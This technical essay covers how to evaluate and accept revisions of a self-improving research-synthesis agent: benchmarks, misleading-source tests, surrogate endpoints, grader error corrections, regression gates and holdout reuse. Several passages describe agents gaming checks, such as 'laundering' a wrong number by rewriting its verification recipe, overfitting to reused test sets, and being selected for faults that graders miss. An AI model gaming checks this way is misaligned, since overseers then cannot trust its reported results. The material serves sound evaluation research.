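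To separate noise from taste, a developer can show the same expert the same pair of outputs again a few weeks later. If experts contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement is mostly noise and more votes will help. If each expert is consistent but they still disagree with each other, the developer should find out why.

Both explanations are probably right about different parts of a report. Whether a trial found an effect on reading is a factual question, so two experts who disagree about it should go back to the trial. How much space the trial deserves depends on the reader. For questions like that, the synthesis agent's developer could record separate scores for policy advisers and researchers. A candidate that gains 6 points with advisers and loses 4 with researchers would look like a 2-point improvement in an average weighted 60:40 toward advisers.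 With separate scores, the developer might instead keep both versions and ask users which kind of report they want.

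## Tasks with known answers and outcomes seen later

Experts who disagree about which of two reports is better may still agree on what a particular trial found. A developer can therefore test an agent on tasks with known answers. The developer can also track what happens to the agent's reports later, such as whether anyone has to correct them. Neither signal depends on an overall opinion of the text. Known answers can give a score within hours, but they usually cover only part of the job. Later outcomes are closer to what readers care about, but they are slow and incomplete.

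### Short-answer questions

BrowseComp is a benchmark that tests research agents on obscure facts that take a lot of browsing to find. Marking is easy because a program or a model only has to compare a short answer with the correct one, and a wrong answer scores nothing, however confident or well written it is.

The scores are still less repeatable than those from a test suite, because search results change. Shao, Asai and colleagues (*DR Tulu*, 2025) sent 100 queries to Google twice, a week apart, and on average only 6 of the top 10 results appeared both times. They also ran GPT-4.1 twice on 300 short questions, and its final answer differed on 29% of them. BrowseComp-Plus removes one source of variation by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of documents. *CAFE* (2026) used it to test a small self-improving search agent. Training on other search tasks raised the agent's share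 of exactly correct answers from 4.4% to 7.7%. Some search skill therefore carries over to harder questions, though these too have short answers.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes looking up sparse facts from reconciling many sources in an organised, consistent report. An agent might find the sample size of an obscure class-size trial but be unable to explain why its results differ from those of four other trials.

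Shao and colleagues argue against relying on short questions for training. Most open research agents had learned from such questions because a program can check the answers. A long report has no single correct answer to check against, so these training methods "don't directly transfer", according to *DR Tulu* (2025), Ai2's blog post about the same work. The researchers' agent, DR Tulu, first imitated GPT-5 on a mixture of long and short tasks. It then trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks only, using rubrics that changed during training. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks that require long answers.

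| Agent | Main training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | No research training | 31.9 |
| ASearcher-Web-7B | Short answers | 10.3 |
| Search-R1-7B | Short answers | 14.9 |
| WebThinker-32B | Short answers | 28.9 |
| WebExplorer-8B | Short answers | 44.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | Short answers | 50.0 |
| DR Tulu-8B | Long answers, with some short ones early on | 65.6 |

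These scores are weaker evidence than they look. The agents have different base models, and two of the agents trained on short answers easily beat Qwen3-8B. The agents trained on short answers also gave no citations, which lowered their scores on one of the benchmarks. WebThinker's average rose from 28.9 to 50.2 when the researchers ran the same model in a mode designed for writing reports. On one benchmark, that mode made its answers about 48 times longer. Much of its original low score was therefore due to short answers, which a developer can change without retraining the model.

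A more controlled comparison used one base model and varied the examples it imitated. Removing the long examples substantially lowered scores on every long-answer benchmark. Removing the short ones barely affected those scores but hurt performance on short questions. This is good evidence that short examples can't replace long ones. The experiment changed the examples and not the reward, so it is only indirect evidence about a loop that keeps whichever revision answers more short questions correctly.

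Shao and colleagues kept some short questions in the mixture so that the agent could still answer simple questions briefly. They used the known answers to discard examples in which GPT-5 had answered incorrectly. Later training on long tasks alone raised the agent's average on three short-answer benchmarks from 58.0 to 61.3, so skills carried over from long tasks to short ones.

Training on short questions can also change how a model handles long answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models on short questions, some of which had no answer. One of the models then declined about 30% of the questions on a difficult long-answer test instead of making unsupported claims. Long answers became more accurate but contained fewer claims. An agent trained this way might write a more reliable synthesis that leaves out more of the evidence.

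A developer can also ask for a full report that should contain a known answer. Shao and colleagues wrote 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, each requiring a report with citations. Experts had already agreed on one to three key facts that each report should contain. Systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini included more of these facts than DR Tulu, but DR Tulu was competitive on how well its sources supported its claims, so a grader still has to check the rest of the report. Han and colleagues had experts turn short exam questions into report-writing tasks, and reviewers checked that the new wording didn't give away the conclusion. A developer could combine the two methods by keeping the exam answer as a hidden check on the report.

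### Recovering an expert's review

A developer can use thousands of published expert reviews as known answers. The agent gets a review's topic and writes its own review, and the developer measures how much of the expert's material it includes.

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on writing the "related work" sections of 63 recent computer science papers. The agent sees a paper's abstract and can search only for work published before the paper. A model extracts the essential facts, or "nuggets", from the human-written section and marks which of its references are important. The agent's score includes the share of these facts and the share of these important references that it recovers.

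OpenAI's research agent recovered 39% of the facts and 19% of the important references, but a model grader preferred its organisation to the human author's in 86% of comparisons. Measuring how many facts a report recovers therefore reveals omissions that good organisation can hide.

Better sources improve the text, but only up to a point. When Patel and colleagues gave their own system all the important references, the share of the facts it included rose from 31% to 53%. Some of the missing facts may have come from references marked as unimportant, and others may have been reasonable to omit.

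The list of important references is uncertain. The labels from the model that made it matched those of human annotators on 65.9% of references, and the model missed nearly half of the references the annotators thought important. The annotators judged that an author could leave out or replace about 28% of the references the model marked as important. Patel and colleagues describe the expert's list as one reasonable set among many. A loop that treats it as the only correct set will teach the agent to copy one author's choices, including the choice to ignore unfavourable trials.

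*SurGE* (Su, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses 205 full surveys and a collection of about 1.09 million papers. It measures coverage mainly by recall, the share of the expert's references that the new survey cites. The best system reached only 8.7%. Su and colleagues blame how systems select and combine papers, because their search tool found 68% of the expert references in its top 1,000 results. But the systems received only the top 100 results, which contained 37%. The gap between 37% and 8.7% still supports their conclusion, though less strongly.

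An agent that cited all 100 papers without reading them would have had more than four times the best recall, so precision matters too. *SurveyEval* (2025) defines precision as the share of an agent's references that appear on the expert's list, so an agent loses precision by citing a good trial that was published after the expert finished writing.

There is little evidence that better recall makes a better survey overall. Across the six systems in *SurGE*, the ranking by recall and a model grader's ranking by content quality correlate at only about 0.09. The content score covers qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition, so it may measure something different from recall. The correlation is also very imprecise because it is based on only six systems.

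### Errors planted in the source material

A synthesis agent has to notice when a source is wrong. A developer can test this by planting a false document among the sources, and will know what a careful reader should conclude.

*DRNOISE* (2026) contains 100 tasks, each in a clean and a misleading version. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right answer, but no single document states it. The misleading version adds a short trade article that names the wrong supplier. Across all tasks, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% on the clean versions to 15.7% on the misleading ones, and three other strong models lost between 70 and 88 points. In a different agent framework, GPT-5.4 lost 48 points, so the size of the drop depends partly on the software around the model.

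Agents can fail by not finding the evidence against a false claim or by ignoring it. If r is the chance that an agent finds that evidence before it stops searching, then the chance that it gives the false answer is

(1 − r) × a + r × b,

where a is the chance of giving the false answer without the evidence and b is the chance of giving it despite the evidence. Suppose r is 0.5, a is 0.9 and b is 0.4. The agent gives the false answer 65% of the time, and searching longer can never get that below 40% unless b also falls. *DRNOISE* found failures of both kinds. A developer should therefore read the search logs before adding an instruction to search more.

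The same weakness affects full reports. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) created 5,933 misleading documents and counted how often an agent's finished report endorsed the false conclusion. The source's apparent authority and style of presentation affected the results, but adding more misleading documents after the first made little difference. Models consistently recognised the documents as misleading when they checked them separately, yet agents still adopted the false conclusions during long research tasks. Defences before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. An agent that improves on the short tasks could plausibly also write more reliable reports, but a developer would have to test the same revision on both to find out.

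Planted errors can also test how well an agent checks a draft. *ScientistCrew* (2026) swaps citations so that they no longer support a sentence, and changes a result that held "on digits" to one that held "on both datasets". A hurried author might make similar mistakes, though real errors may be less clear-cut. An agent could also learn to distrust everything, so the tests should include sound drafts and sources.

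*PaperAnchor* (2026) plants wrong numbers in drafts where each number has a recipe for recalculating it. It then records whether the agent corrects the wrong number, deletes it, leaves it alone or "launders" it by changing the recipe so that the wrong number passes the check. A score that counted only failed checks would treat laundering as a correction and would also reward an agent for deleting every number it was unsure about.

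### Questions a reader should be able to answer

A good synthesis should enable its reader to answer questions about the subject. *SurveyBench* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests this by giving a model passages from a survey. The model must answer using only those passages, or report that the survey has no relevant content. Another model marks the answer and gives it zero if the passages don't support it. Some questions are general, such as how a field developed, and others are based on details in a human-written survey on the same topic.

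The detailed questions showed large differences that the model graders had missed. Without a human survey for comparison, the graders gave all four systems between 4.97 and 5.00 out of 5 for content, slightly above the 4.94 they gave the human surveys. On the detailed questions, the systems scored 1.5 to 3.2 out of 10. The human surveys counted as 10, partly because the questions came from human surveys. A system that made different but reasonable choices about what to cover would lose marks.

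The system with the longest surveys did best on the detailed questions, while OpenAI's agent did best on five of the seven kinds of general question. A longer survey gives a model more places to find an answer, and a model won't skip pages as a tired person might. A word limit would help, as would testing people on the same questions with a fixed reading time.

A reader can also answer confidently from a report that is wrong. The detailed questions have reference answers, which should catch some errors. The general questions don't, so the marker mainly checks whether the survey supports the answer. For the synthesis agent, a developer could write ten questions about class sizes, based on trials that an expert has checked, and keep them hidden from the agent. But if the loop uses the same ten questions every week, the agent may end up writing a report that answers little else.

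### Outcomes that arrive later

Some evidence about a report appears only after the agent has finished it. An editor may rewrite a paragraph before publication, a reader may find a mistake that needs a correction, or a client may accept the report or send it back. These people have a reason to care about the work, whereas the evaluators in the Remote Labor Index had to imagine what a reasonable client would do. A user's thumbs-up is also an outcome, but it mostly reflects a first impression.

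The developer can test some claims more directly by waiting for the outcome. If the agent gives a 70% chance that a trial now under way will find an effect, the developer can later calculate the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecast scores 0.09 if the trial finds an effect and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. The developer should choose the questions, because an agent that chooses its own can score well by forecasting near-certainties. A replication can also test a claim, but a single result is weak evidence, because even a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five.

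The most obvious problem with outcomes seen later is delay. If corrections to a report take six months on average and the loop adopts a revision every week, the agent will be 26 versions past the one that wrote the report when a typical correction arrives. Delay also makes the newest version look better than it is, because readers have had less time to find its mistakes. A fair comparison counts corrections over the same period after each report's publication, such as the first 90 days.

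To avoid waiting for an outcome, a developer can give the agent a question whose answer is now known and only the documents available before the answer came out. The model may have learned the answer during its original training, so the question should concern events after that training ended.

Missing data can be more misleading than delay. A report with no corrections may be accurate, or nobody may have checked it. Suppose one version of an agent makes 40 serious errors in 1,000 reports and readers notice half of them, while another makes 60 and readers notice a quarter. The second version will receive fewer corrections, 15 compared with 20, even though it made more errors. A developer can estimate how many errors readers miss by having an expert check a random sample of reports, including those that drew no complaints. Data from forecasts and replications is also incomplete, because some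 forecast questions never resolve and researchers choose which findings to replicate.

Outcomes can also differ for reasons unrelated to the agent. Users might give the new version harder questions because they trust it more, or an editor might make fewer changes during a busy month. The usual remedy for this confounding is to assign each request to a version at random. Random assignment makes the requests comparable, but it can't fix missing data caused by the new version. If the new version writes reports so long that people stop checking them, corrections may fall even if the reports haven't improved.

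Comparing two versions of an agent on a rare outcome takes many reports. With the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), distinguishing a 2% correction rate from a 3% one takes about 3,800 reports from each version. Few developers can wait for that many before every change, so they will mostly rely on faster scores and need to know when those scores predict the outcome.

### When a better score comes with a worse outcome

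Medical researchers face the same problem when patients' outcomes take years to appear. A trial might use blood pressure as a *surrogate endpoint*, measuring it instead of waiting for strokes. A surrogate can mislead badly. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death, in people who had had a heart attack. Two of the drugs led to more deaths than a placebo did.

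As *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) emphasises, a strong association with the outcome doesn't make a surrogate valid. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test. Once you know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received should tell you nothing more about the outcome. For an agent, the treatment T is the version that wrote the report, the surrogate S is the grader's score, and the outcome Y is whether the report needs a correction. Prentice's criterion requires

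P(Y | S, T = old) = P(Y | S, T = new).

In other words, reports with the same score should need corrections equally often, whichever version wrote them.

If a revision makes the synthesis agent write longer reports, grader scores will probably rise. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), longer reports scored 9.2 points higher per log unit of length under one model grader and 5.7 under another. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the length corresponds to about 6 and 4 more points, respectively. *LifeSearch* (2026) found a correlation of 0.60 between length and score across 12 systems, although some systems with long reports scored poorly. Both results are associations and don't show that length itself raises scores.

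Longer reports also give the agent more chances to be wrong. If each claim independently has a 0.42% chance of needing a correction, about 8% of reports with 20 claims will need at least one, compared with about 12% of reports with 30 claims. The invented figures below match these percentages.

| | Old version | New, longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with a high grader score | 50% | 80% |
| High-scoring reports that need a correction | 4% | 10% |
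| Low-scoring reports that need a correction | 12% | 20% |
| All reports that need a correction | 8% | 12% |

Within each version, high-scoring reports need fewer corrections than low-scoring ones, so a developer who checked the grader against past corrections would find it useful. The revision also raises the share of high-scoring reports. If high-scoring and low-scoring reports still needed corrections at their old rates, the overall rate would fall from 8% to 5.6%. Instead, it rises to 12%. This is an example of the *surrogate paradox*, in which a change improves a measure correlated with better outcomes but makes the outcomes worse.

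Prentice's criterion fails here because high-scoring reports from the new version need corrections more than twice as often as those from the old one. To detect this, the developer needs to check the grader against outcomes from both versions, not just the old one.

Meeting the criterion doesn't rule out the paradox either. Suppose reports scoring 50 need corrections 40% of the time, those scoring 80 need them 5% of the time, and those scoring 90 need them 4% of the time, whichever version wrote them. The old version always scores 80. The new one scores 90 on four-fifths of tasks and 50 on the rest, so its average is 82. Its correction rate is 11.2%, more than twice the old version's 5%. Small gains on most reports outweighed large drops on the rest in the average score, but not in the correction rate. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives a related warning that the criterion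 describes a population, so it can hold even when the paradox affects particular individuals.

Statisticians have proposed other criteria. One requires that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate also has no effect on the outcome. Another requires that the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* notes that the paradox can occur under both. The second also fits a grader's score poorly. Lowering blood pressure may itself prevent a stroke, but readers never see the grader's score, so a higher score can't itself prevent a mistake and can only reflect a change in the report.

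Corrections are a proxy too. In the example, each claim is as reliable as before, and some readers might accept a few more corrections in return for 50% more evidence. A loop that only minimised corrections could produce short, vague reports that contain nothing to correct. The developer should also record the number of corrections per claim, how serious each correction was, and how much of the important evidence the report covered.

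The developer can check whether the grader's score works as a surrogate by comparing how each revision already in use changed the score with how it later changed the number of corrections. If revisions that lengthened reports often raised both the score and the number of corrections, a higher score is poor evidence that another such revision is an improvement.

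## Regression gates: deciding whether a revision is kept

Even when a signal predicts later corrections well, the loop still needs a rule for comparing the scores of the old and new versions of the synthesis agent and deciding whether to keep the new one. The simplest rule keeps the new version if its average score is higher. Most loops use something close to this, which researchers call greedy acceptance. *SAGE* (2026), which introduces a stricter gate, traces two failures to greedy acceptance. An average can hide tasks that the agent used to do well and now does badly, and on a small, noisy set of tasks the higher score may just be luck.

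### Building a gate

A developer could build a gate for the synthesis agent in six steps:

1. Choose the tasks and freeze them. They should be questions that users really asked, including some the agent has got wrong. Anthropic's guide to testing coding agents suggests 20 to 50 real tasks, plus a permanent new test after every incident.
2. Fix the grader's model version, instructions and rubric. If any of these has to change, regrade the incumbent's stored reports too, or a more generous grader will look like a better agent.
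3. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks, several times each, because an agent can write a good report one day and a poor one the next.
4. Compare the results task by task, counting fixes (tasks that went from fail to pass) and regressions (tasks that went from pass to fail).
5. Set hard limits on critical failures, such as an invented study, that no gain elsewhere can offset.
6. Keep the incumbent ready to restore.

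The model that writes the revisions shouldn't have access to all the information the gate uses. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can improve other agents' prompts and code, and splits its tasks into three sets. The improving model receives each result and its log for development tasks, but only the average result for validation tasks. A server runs the test tasks after the model has chosen its final version.

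An example in Anthropic's guide shows why step 5 matters. Someone shortens the instructions of an insurer's coding agent and deletes a line that forbids logging full responses. The line looks redundant because another rule already keeps fields marked as private out of the logs. But one unmarked field holds free text, including a customer's name and phone number, and a frozen test catches the leak. If the other 49 tests in a set of 50 still passed, the average would fall by only 2 points.

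A hard limit needs a reliable check. If a grader wrongly reports an invented study in 1% of sound reports, it will raise at least one false alarm in 63% of 100-report runs, so a person should confirm each alarm before the gate rejects a candidate. A clean run also doesn't show that an agent never invents studies, because one that does so in 3% of its reports still has about a 5% chance of producing 100 reports without an invented study.

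Rollback is harder for an agent with a memory. If a bad version has been in use for a week, the notes it saved will continue to mislead the version that replaces it. The developer should save and restore the prompts, tools, memory and weights together.

### AgentDevel's flip-based gate

Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, treats each revision like a software release. In each round, a model studies the agent's failures and writes one candidate. The gate then looks mainly at flips. Let p(x) be 1 if a version passes task x and 0 if it fails. A pass-to-fail flip is a task with

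p_incumbent(x) = 1 and p_candidate(x) = 0,

and a fail-to-pass flip is the reverse. The regression rate is the number of pass-to-fail flips divided by the number of tasks the incumbent passed. The gate accepts a candidate that has few regressions and enough fixes, provided the fixes mostly concern the faults that the revision was supposed to address. AgentDevel sets no universal thresholds, so each developer has to choose them.

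The table shows some of the gate's decisions on StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark. The hit rate indicates how well the improvements matched the revision's stated purpose.

| Round | Fixes | Regressions | Regression rate | Hit rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | 0.6% | 0.74 | Accept |
| 3 | 42 | 28 | 4.0% | 0.41 | Reject |
| 7 | 9 | 15 | 2.1% | 0.52 | Reject |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.3% | 0.92 | Accept |
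| 11 | 2 | 3 | 0.4% | 0.67 | Reject |

The candidate from round 3 fixed 14 more tasks than it broke, so greedy acceptance would have kept it. The gate rejected it because it broke 28 tasks.

With the underlying model unchanged, the agent's success rate rose from 15% to 30% on SWE-bench Verified and from 17% to 35.5% on WebArena, which consists of tasks on websites. These gains come from the whole system, so Zhang tested the gate's effect by repeating the WebArena experiment without it. Regressions rose from 18 to 95, and four releases broke more tasks than a preset limit allowed, compared with none when the gate was in place. The gate did not improve the final test score, which was 34.2% with it and 35.0% without it.

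The full system also shows a sign of overfitting, since it passed 78.5% of the tasks used during development but scored only 34.2% on the test. The gate checked candidates on the same tasks that the improving model had studied, so a low regression rate on those tasks may overstate how well the agent keeps its abilities on others.

All the evidence for AgentDevel comes from execution-heavy benchmarks (software repairs, websites and tool calls). AgentDevel uses a program's verdict where a program can check the result, and a model grader otherwise. Open-ended work needs the model grader, which Zhang doesn't test separately. The paper also assumes that the grader always gives the same verdict on the same input, but even a grader like that could change its verdict because the candidate worded a sentence differently. AgentDevel's accepted rounds had only two to five regressions each, and an imperfect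 grader can easily produce that many by itself.

### What an imperfect grader does to 100 tasks

Suppose a grader passes 90% of good reports and 20% of bad ones. If 60 of the incumbent's 100 reports are good, the grader passes 54 of those and 8 of the 40 bad ones, for a measured pass rate of 62%. If 65 of the candidate's 100 reports are good, its measured pass rate is 65.5%. The measured gain is 3.5 points, while the true gain is 5, because the grader multiplies every true difference by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

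The flips are a bigger problem. Suppose the developer grades the same incumbent reports twice, and the grader's errors are independent each time.

| Reports | Number | Chance of a pass, then a fail | False regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 5.4 |
| Bad | 40 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 6.4 |
| All | 100 | | 11.8 |

For an unchanged agent, the gate counts about 12 regressions and, on average, as many fixes. A limit of five regressions would reject this agent almost every time, so the thresholds from AgentDevel's experiments can't be used with a noisy grader. In round 3 the incumbent had passed about 700 tasks. With the same mix of good and bad outputs, this grader would have produced around 130 false regressions among them.

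With a majority vote over three gradings of each report, the grader passes 97% of good reports and 10% of bad ones, and the number of false regressions falls to about five.

A gate can also allow for noise by weighing regressions against fixes. Say the candidate has 12 fixes and 5 regressions, a lead of 7 points. McNemar's test ignores the 83 tasks whose verdict stayed the same. If the two versions were equally good, each of the other 17 would be as likely to be a fix as a regression, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5, in either direction, is

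2 × 9,402 ÷ 131,072 = 0.14.

Luck alone would produce a result like this about one time in seven, so it's weak evidence that the candidate is better.

Real improvements are hard to detect for the same reason. Suppose the candidate turns 5 bad reports in every 100 into good ones and changes nothing else. With this grader, the developer needs about 1,600 tasks for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. With three gradings per report, about 580 tasks are enough. The total number of gradings is similar, but the agent writes far fewer reports, and writing a report usually costs more than grading it. The saving depends on the grader's errors being independent. A grader that overrates a report because of its confident tone will probably do so all three times.

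### Correcting for known grader errors

If the developer knows the grader's error rates, simple algebra can undo the shrinkage. Let q₁ be the share of good reports that the grader passes, q₀ the share of bad reports that it fails, and p the share of all reports that it passes. The Rogan–Gladen estimate of the true pass rate is

(p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example, this gives (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ 0.7 = 0.60, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this estimate for model graders, with q₀ and q₁ measured on human-labelled outputs.

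The human labels limit the precision of the estimated pass rate, because more automatic verdicts can't remove the uncertainty in the human calibration (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026). If experts label 50 good and 50 bad reports, the estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, even if the grader marks a million more. A weak grader makes this worse (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If it passes 60% of good reports and 50% of bad ones, the correction divides by the difference, 0.1, which multiplies any error in the measured pass rate by ten.

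If the grader's error rates are the same for two versions, the correction can't change which one is ahead or make the result more certain, because it divides both the measured difference and the noise by 0.7. The correction is more useful for checking one version against a fixed standard. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this with a test that accounts for the estimated error rates and limits how often a substandard system passes.

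Error rates measured on old reports may also be wrong for the new version. Suppose 60% of a candidate's reports are still good, but its bad ones are more convincing, so the grader passes 35% of them instead of 20%. Its measured pass rate is 68%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives (0.68 − 0.2) ÷ 0.7, or about 69%, which increases the false gain from 6 points to almost 9.

Researchers who use these corrections often state the assumption. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses a judge to compare two models, and notes that its method applies only if the judge is equally accurate on both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers. Its calibration set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, and the paper calls the transfer of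 error rates to those pairs "plausible but untested". The assumption is less likely to hold for a self-improving agent, because the loop selects candidates that the grader scores highly. Among equally good candidates, it will tend to select the one whose faults the grader misses.

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a few human labels with many grader verdicts in a different way:

estimate = grader's pass rate on many reports + (human pass rate − grader's pass rate on the labelled reports).

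For the convincing candidate, the grader passes 68% of 1,000 reports. The developer takes a random sample of another 50 reports. The grader passes 35 of these (70%) and experts pass 31 (62%), so the estimate is 68% + 62% − 70% = 60%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the human labels remove the grader's systematic error, and each extra automatic verdict makes the estimate more precise without adding bias.

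This correction works only if the labelled reports come from the candidate. On the incumbent's reports, the grader's score was only 2 points too high. Subtracting those 2 points from the candidate's 68% would give 66%, which is still 6 points too high. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that the labels for PPI++, a refined version of the method, depend on the model being evaluated. Rogan–Gladen error rates can in principle be used for several models, but only if the grader's error rates are the same for all of them.

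New expert labels for every candidate are expensive, and adding grader verdicts improves the estimate only modestly. PPI++ multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight λ, chosen to reduce the estimate's variance. In this example, 50 expert labels alone give an estimate that is typically off by 6.9 points. Adding 1,000 grader verdicts with the best λ reduces that to 5.7, about the same as having 73 expert labels. The developer can save money by asking experts to label only candidates that have already passed the cheaper checks.

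### Choosing the best of many candidates

A loop that tries many candidates will sometimes pick one that scored well by luck, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose it writes 20 candidates, all no better than the incumbent, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, so the best candidate looks about 9 points better than the incumbent. With only four candidates, the best looks about 5 points better.

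Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much loops overestimated their accuracy when small models rewrote their own instructions. When the loop used 16 tasks to choose between versions, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 tasks it had never used. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They found the same problem in GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser. With 16 validation tasks, GEPA's measured gain at classifying questions was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. In arithmetic, its measured gain was 6.2 points, but the program was really 0.9 points worse.

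The simplest remedy is to test the winning revision again on tasks that were not used to choose it. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 such tasks. This removed the average bias from the loop's reported gain and cut the typical error in that figure from 15.5 points to 5.7.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) requires stronger evidence before accepting a candidate. It treats each comparison as a series of bets, with the candidate starting at a stake of 1. Each fix multiplies the stake by 1.5, each regression halves it, and the gate accepts the candidate if the stake ever reaches 20. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, and the developer can check the stake after every task without raising that chance. Eight fixes in a row are enough for acceptance. Twelve fixes and five regressions leave the stake at about 4, although the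 candidate could already have been accepted if enough of the fixes came early.

That 5% applies to each candidate separately. Over 20 worthless candidates, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 64%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) limits the risk for the whole run by giving each successive revision a smaller share of a fixed error budget. Such gates can become so strict that they accept almost nothing, and *SGM* (2025) notes that rejecting every proposal trivially avoids false acceptances.

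*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes TRUST, a gate stricter than greedy acceptance but less strict than SGM. It limits the expected share of accepted revisions that are unacceptably worse than the version they replace. Across six combinations of model and benchmark, an average of 46% of the revisions that greedy acceptance kept were not improvements, compared with 3% for TRUST. Two versions of SGM together accepted three revisions across all the runs.

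Gates that made fewer mistakes didn't reliably produce a better final agent. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the final gain averaged 24.8 points with TRUST and 23.6 with greedy acceptance. In one of ZayxShawn's tests, 42% of the changes that greedy acceptance kept were false improvements, yet it finished level with the stricter gate. *SAGE* reports the best final score in all 20 of its settings. Hu and Tang, who planned their main comparison in advance, found that none of the stricter rules they tried beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. On question classification, McNemar's test finished 7.4 points behind greedy acceptance with one model and 12.3 points behind with another. With only 16 tasks, a one-sided McNemar's test at the 5% level can't accept a revision that fixes fewer than five of them, even if it causes no regressions, so it will miss many real improvements.

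The case for a strict gate is therefore strongest when every accepted version goes straight to users, because a bad version harms them even if a later revision fixes it. If the developer releases only the final version, greedy acceptance followed by a careful test on new tasks may work as well. Most of these experiments used answers that a program could check. A model grader would add its own errors, and careful statistics would not remove a bias it applied to every task.

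### Using a held-out set more than once

A developer with a few hundred good test questions can't use new ones for every candidate, so the gate has to reuse the same held-out set. Each decision then gives the loop a little information about those questions, and after enough rounds the agent may have adapted to the set instead of improving. Ursekar and colleagues found that in 115 of 162 runs, the final version scored lower on the test tasks than the best validation score shown to the model during the search. Differences in difficulty between the two sets may explain some of the gap.

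Two methods from 2015 limit how much a held-out set reveals. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions. It reports a new score only if the entry beats the competitor's previous best by a set amount, and otherwise repeats the old score, so competitors learn nothing from tiny changes. The reusable holdout, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, compares each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. The analyst sees only the training result if the two are close, and otherwise sees the held-out result with random noise added.

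A gate can reveal even less. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, tell the loop only whether the gate accepted each candidate. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every score on the reused set is then within

√[(k ln(T + 1) + ln(2KmT/δ)) ÷ 2n]

of its true value. Here T is the number of decisions, k the largest number of acceptances before the developer replaces the set, K the number of task categories, m the number of versions scored per decision, and n the number of tasks per category. For 100 decisions, 10 acceptances, one category, two versions and δ = 5%, keeping every score within 5 points takes about 11,000 tasks. New tasks for each decision would take about 1,800 every time, or 180,000 in total. Reuse is much cheaper, but few developers of research agents have 11,000 questions with reliable marks.

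These are worst-case figures, described in the paper as loose. In Hamm and Zhang's experiments with a small language model, a reused set of 10 tasks per category overstated the final gain by 6.8 points if the model writing the revisions could see the tasks, and by 4.6 if it couldn't. Using 40 tasks per category cut the overstatement to about 1 point in both cases, a larger reduction than hiding the tasks achieved.

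TRUST instead demands more evidence from tasks that the gate may have used before. In one setting, 23% of accepted revisions were no improvement without this rule, and none were with it. Gao and colleagues don't have a way to determine from the data how much more evidence to demand, so a developer would have to guess. Scarce tasks are probably better used in a small set kept untouched for occasional audits.

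### Comparing a candidate with several earlier versions

A revision can be compared with several existing agents, not just the incumbent. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) compares each new coding agent with up to ten of the strongest existing ones. A model judge picks the better agent in each pair, and the Bradley–Terry model described earlier converts the wins and losses into one strength per agent. Strengths are positive numbers, and an agent's chance of winning is its strength divided by the pair's total, so an agent with a strength of 1.5 should beat one with a strength of 1 in 60% of comparisons. Because a new agent has few results, the method also adds a small artificial count, which keeps a few lucky early wins from giving it an extreme strength.

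One judge compares agents by reading their source code, without seeing their work. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, whereas running an agent on 50 tasks cost about $6. Across 50 agents, the strengths estimated from the comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy when the judge was given the complete code, and 0.40 when it was given only the changes. On a set of command-line tasks, the agent the judge ranked highest solved 36.7% over three full runs. The agent with the highest score on the 50 tasks used during the search solved 28.1%, slightly less than the starting agent's 29.2%, which is an example of the winner's curse. This comparison comes from a single search. A weaker judge also ranked the agents well overall, but it did no better than chance at ordering its top five.

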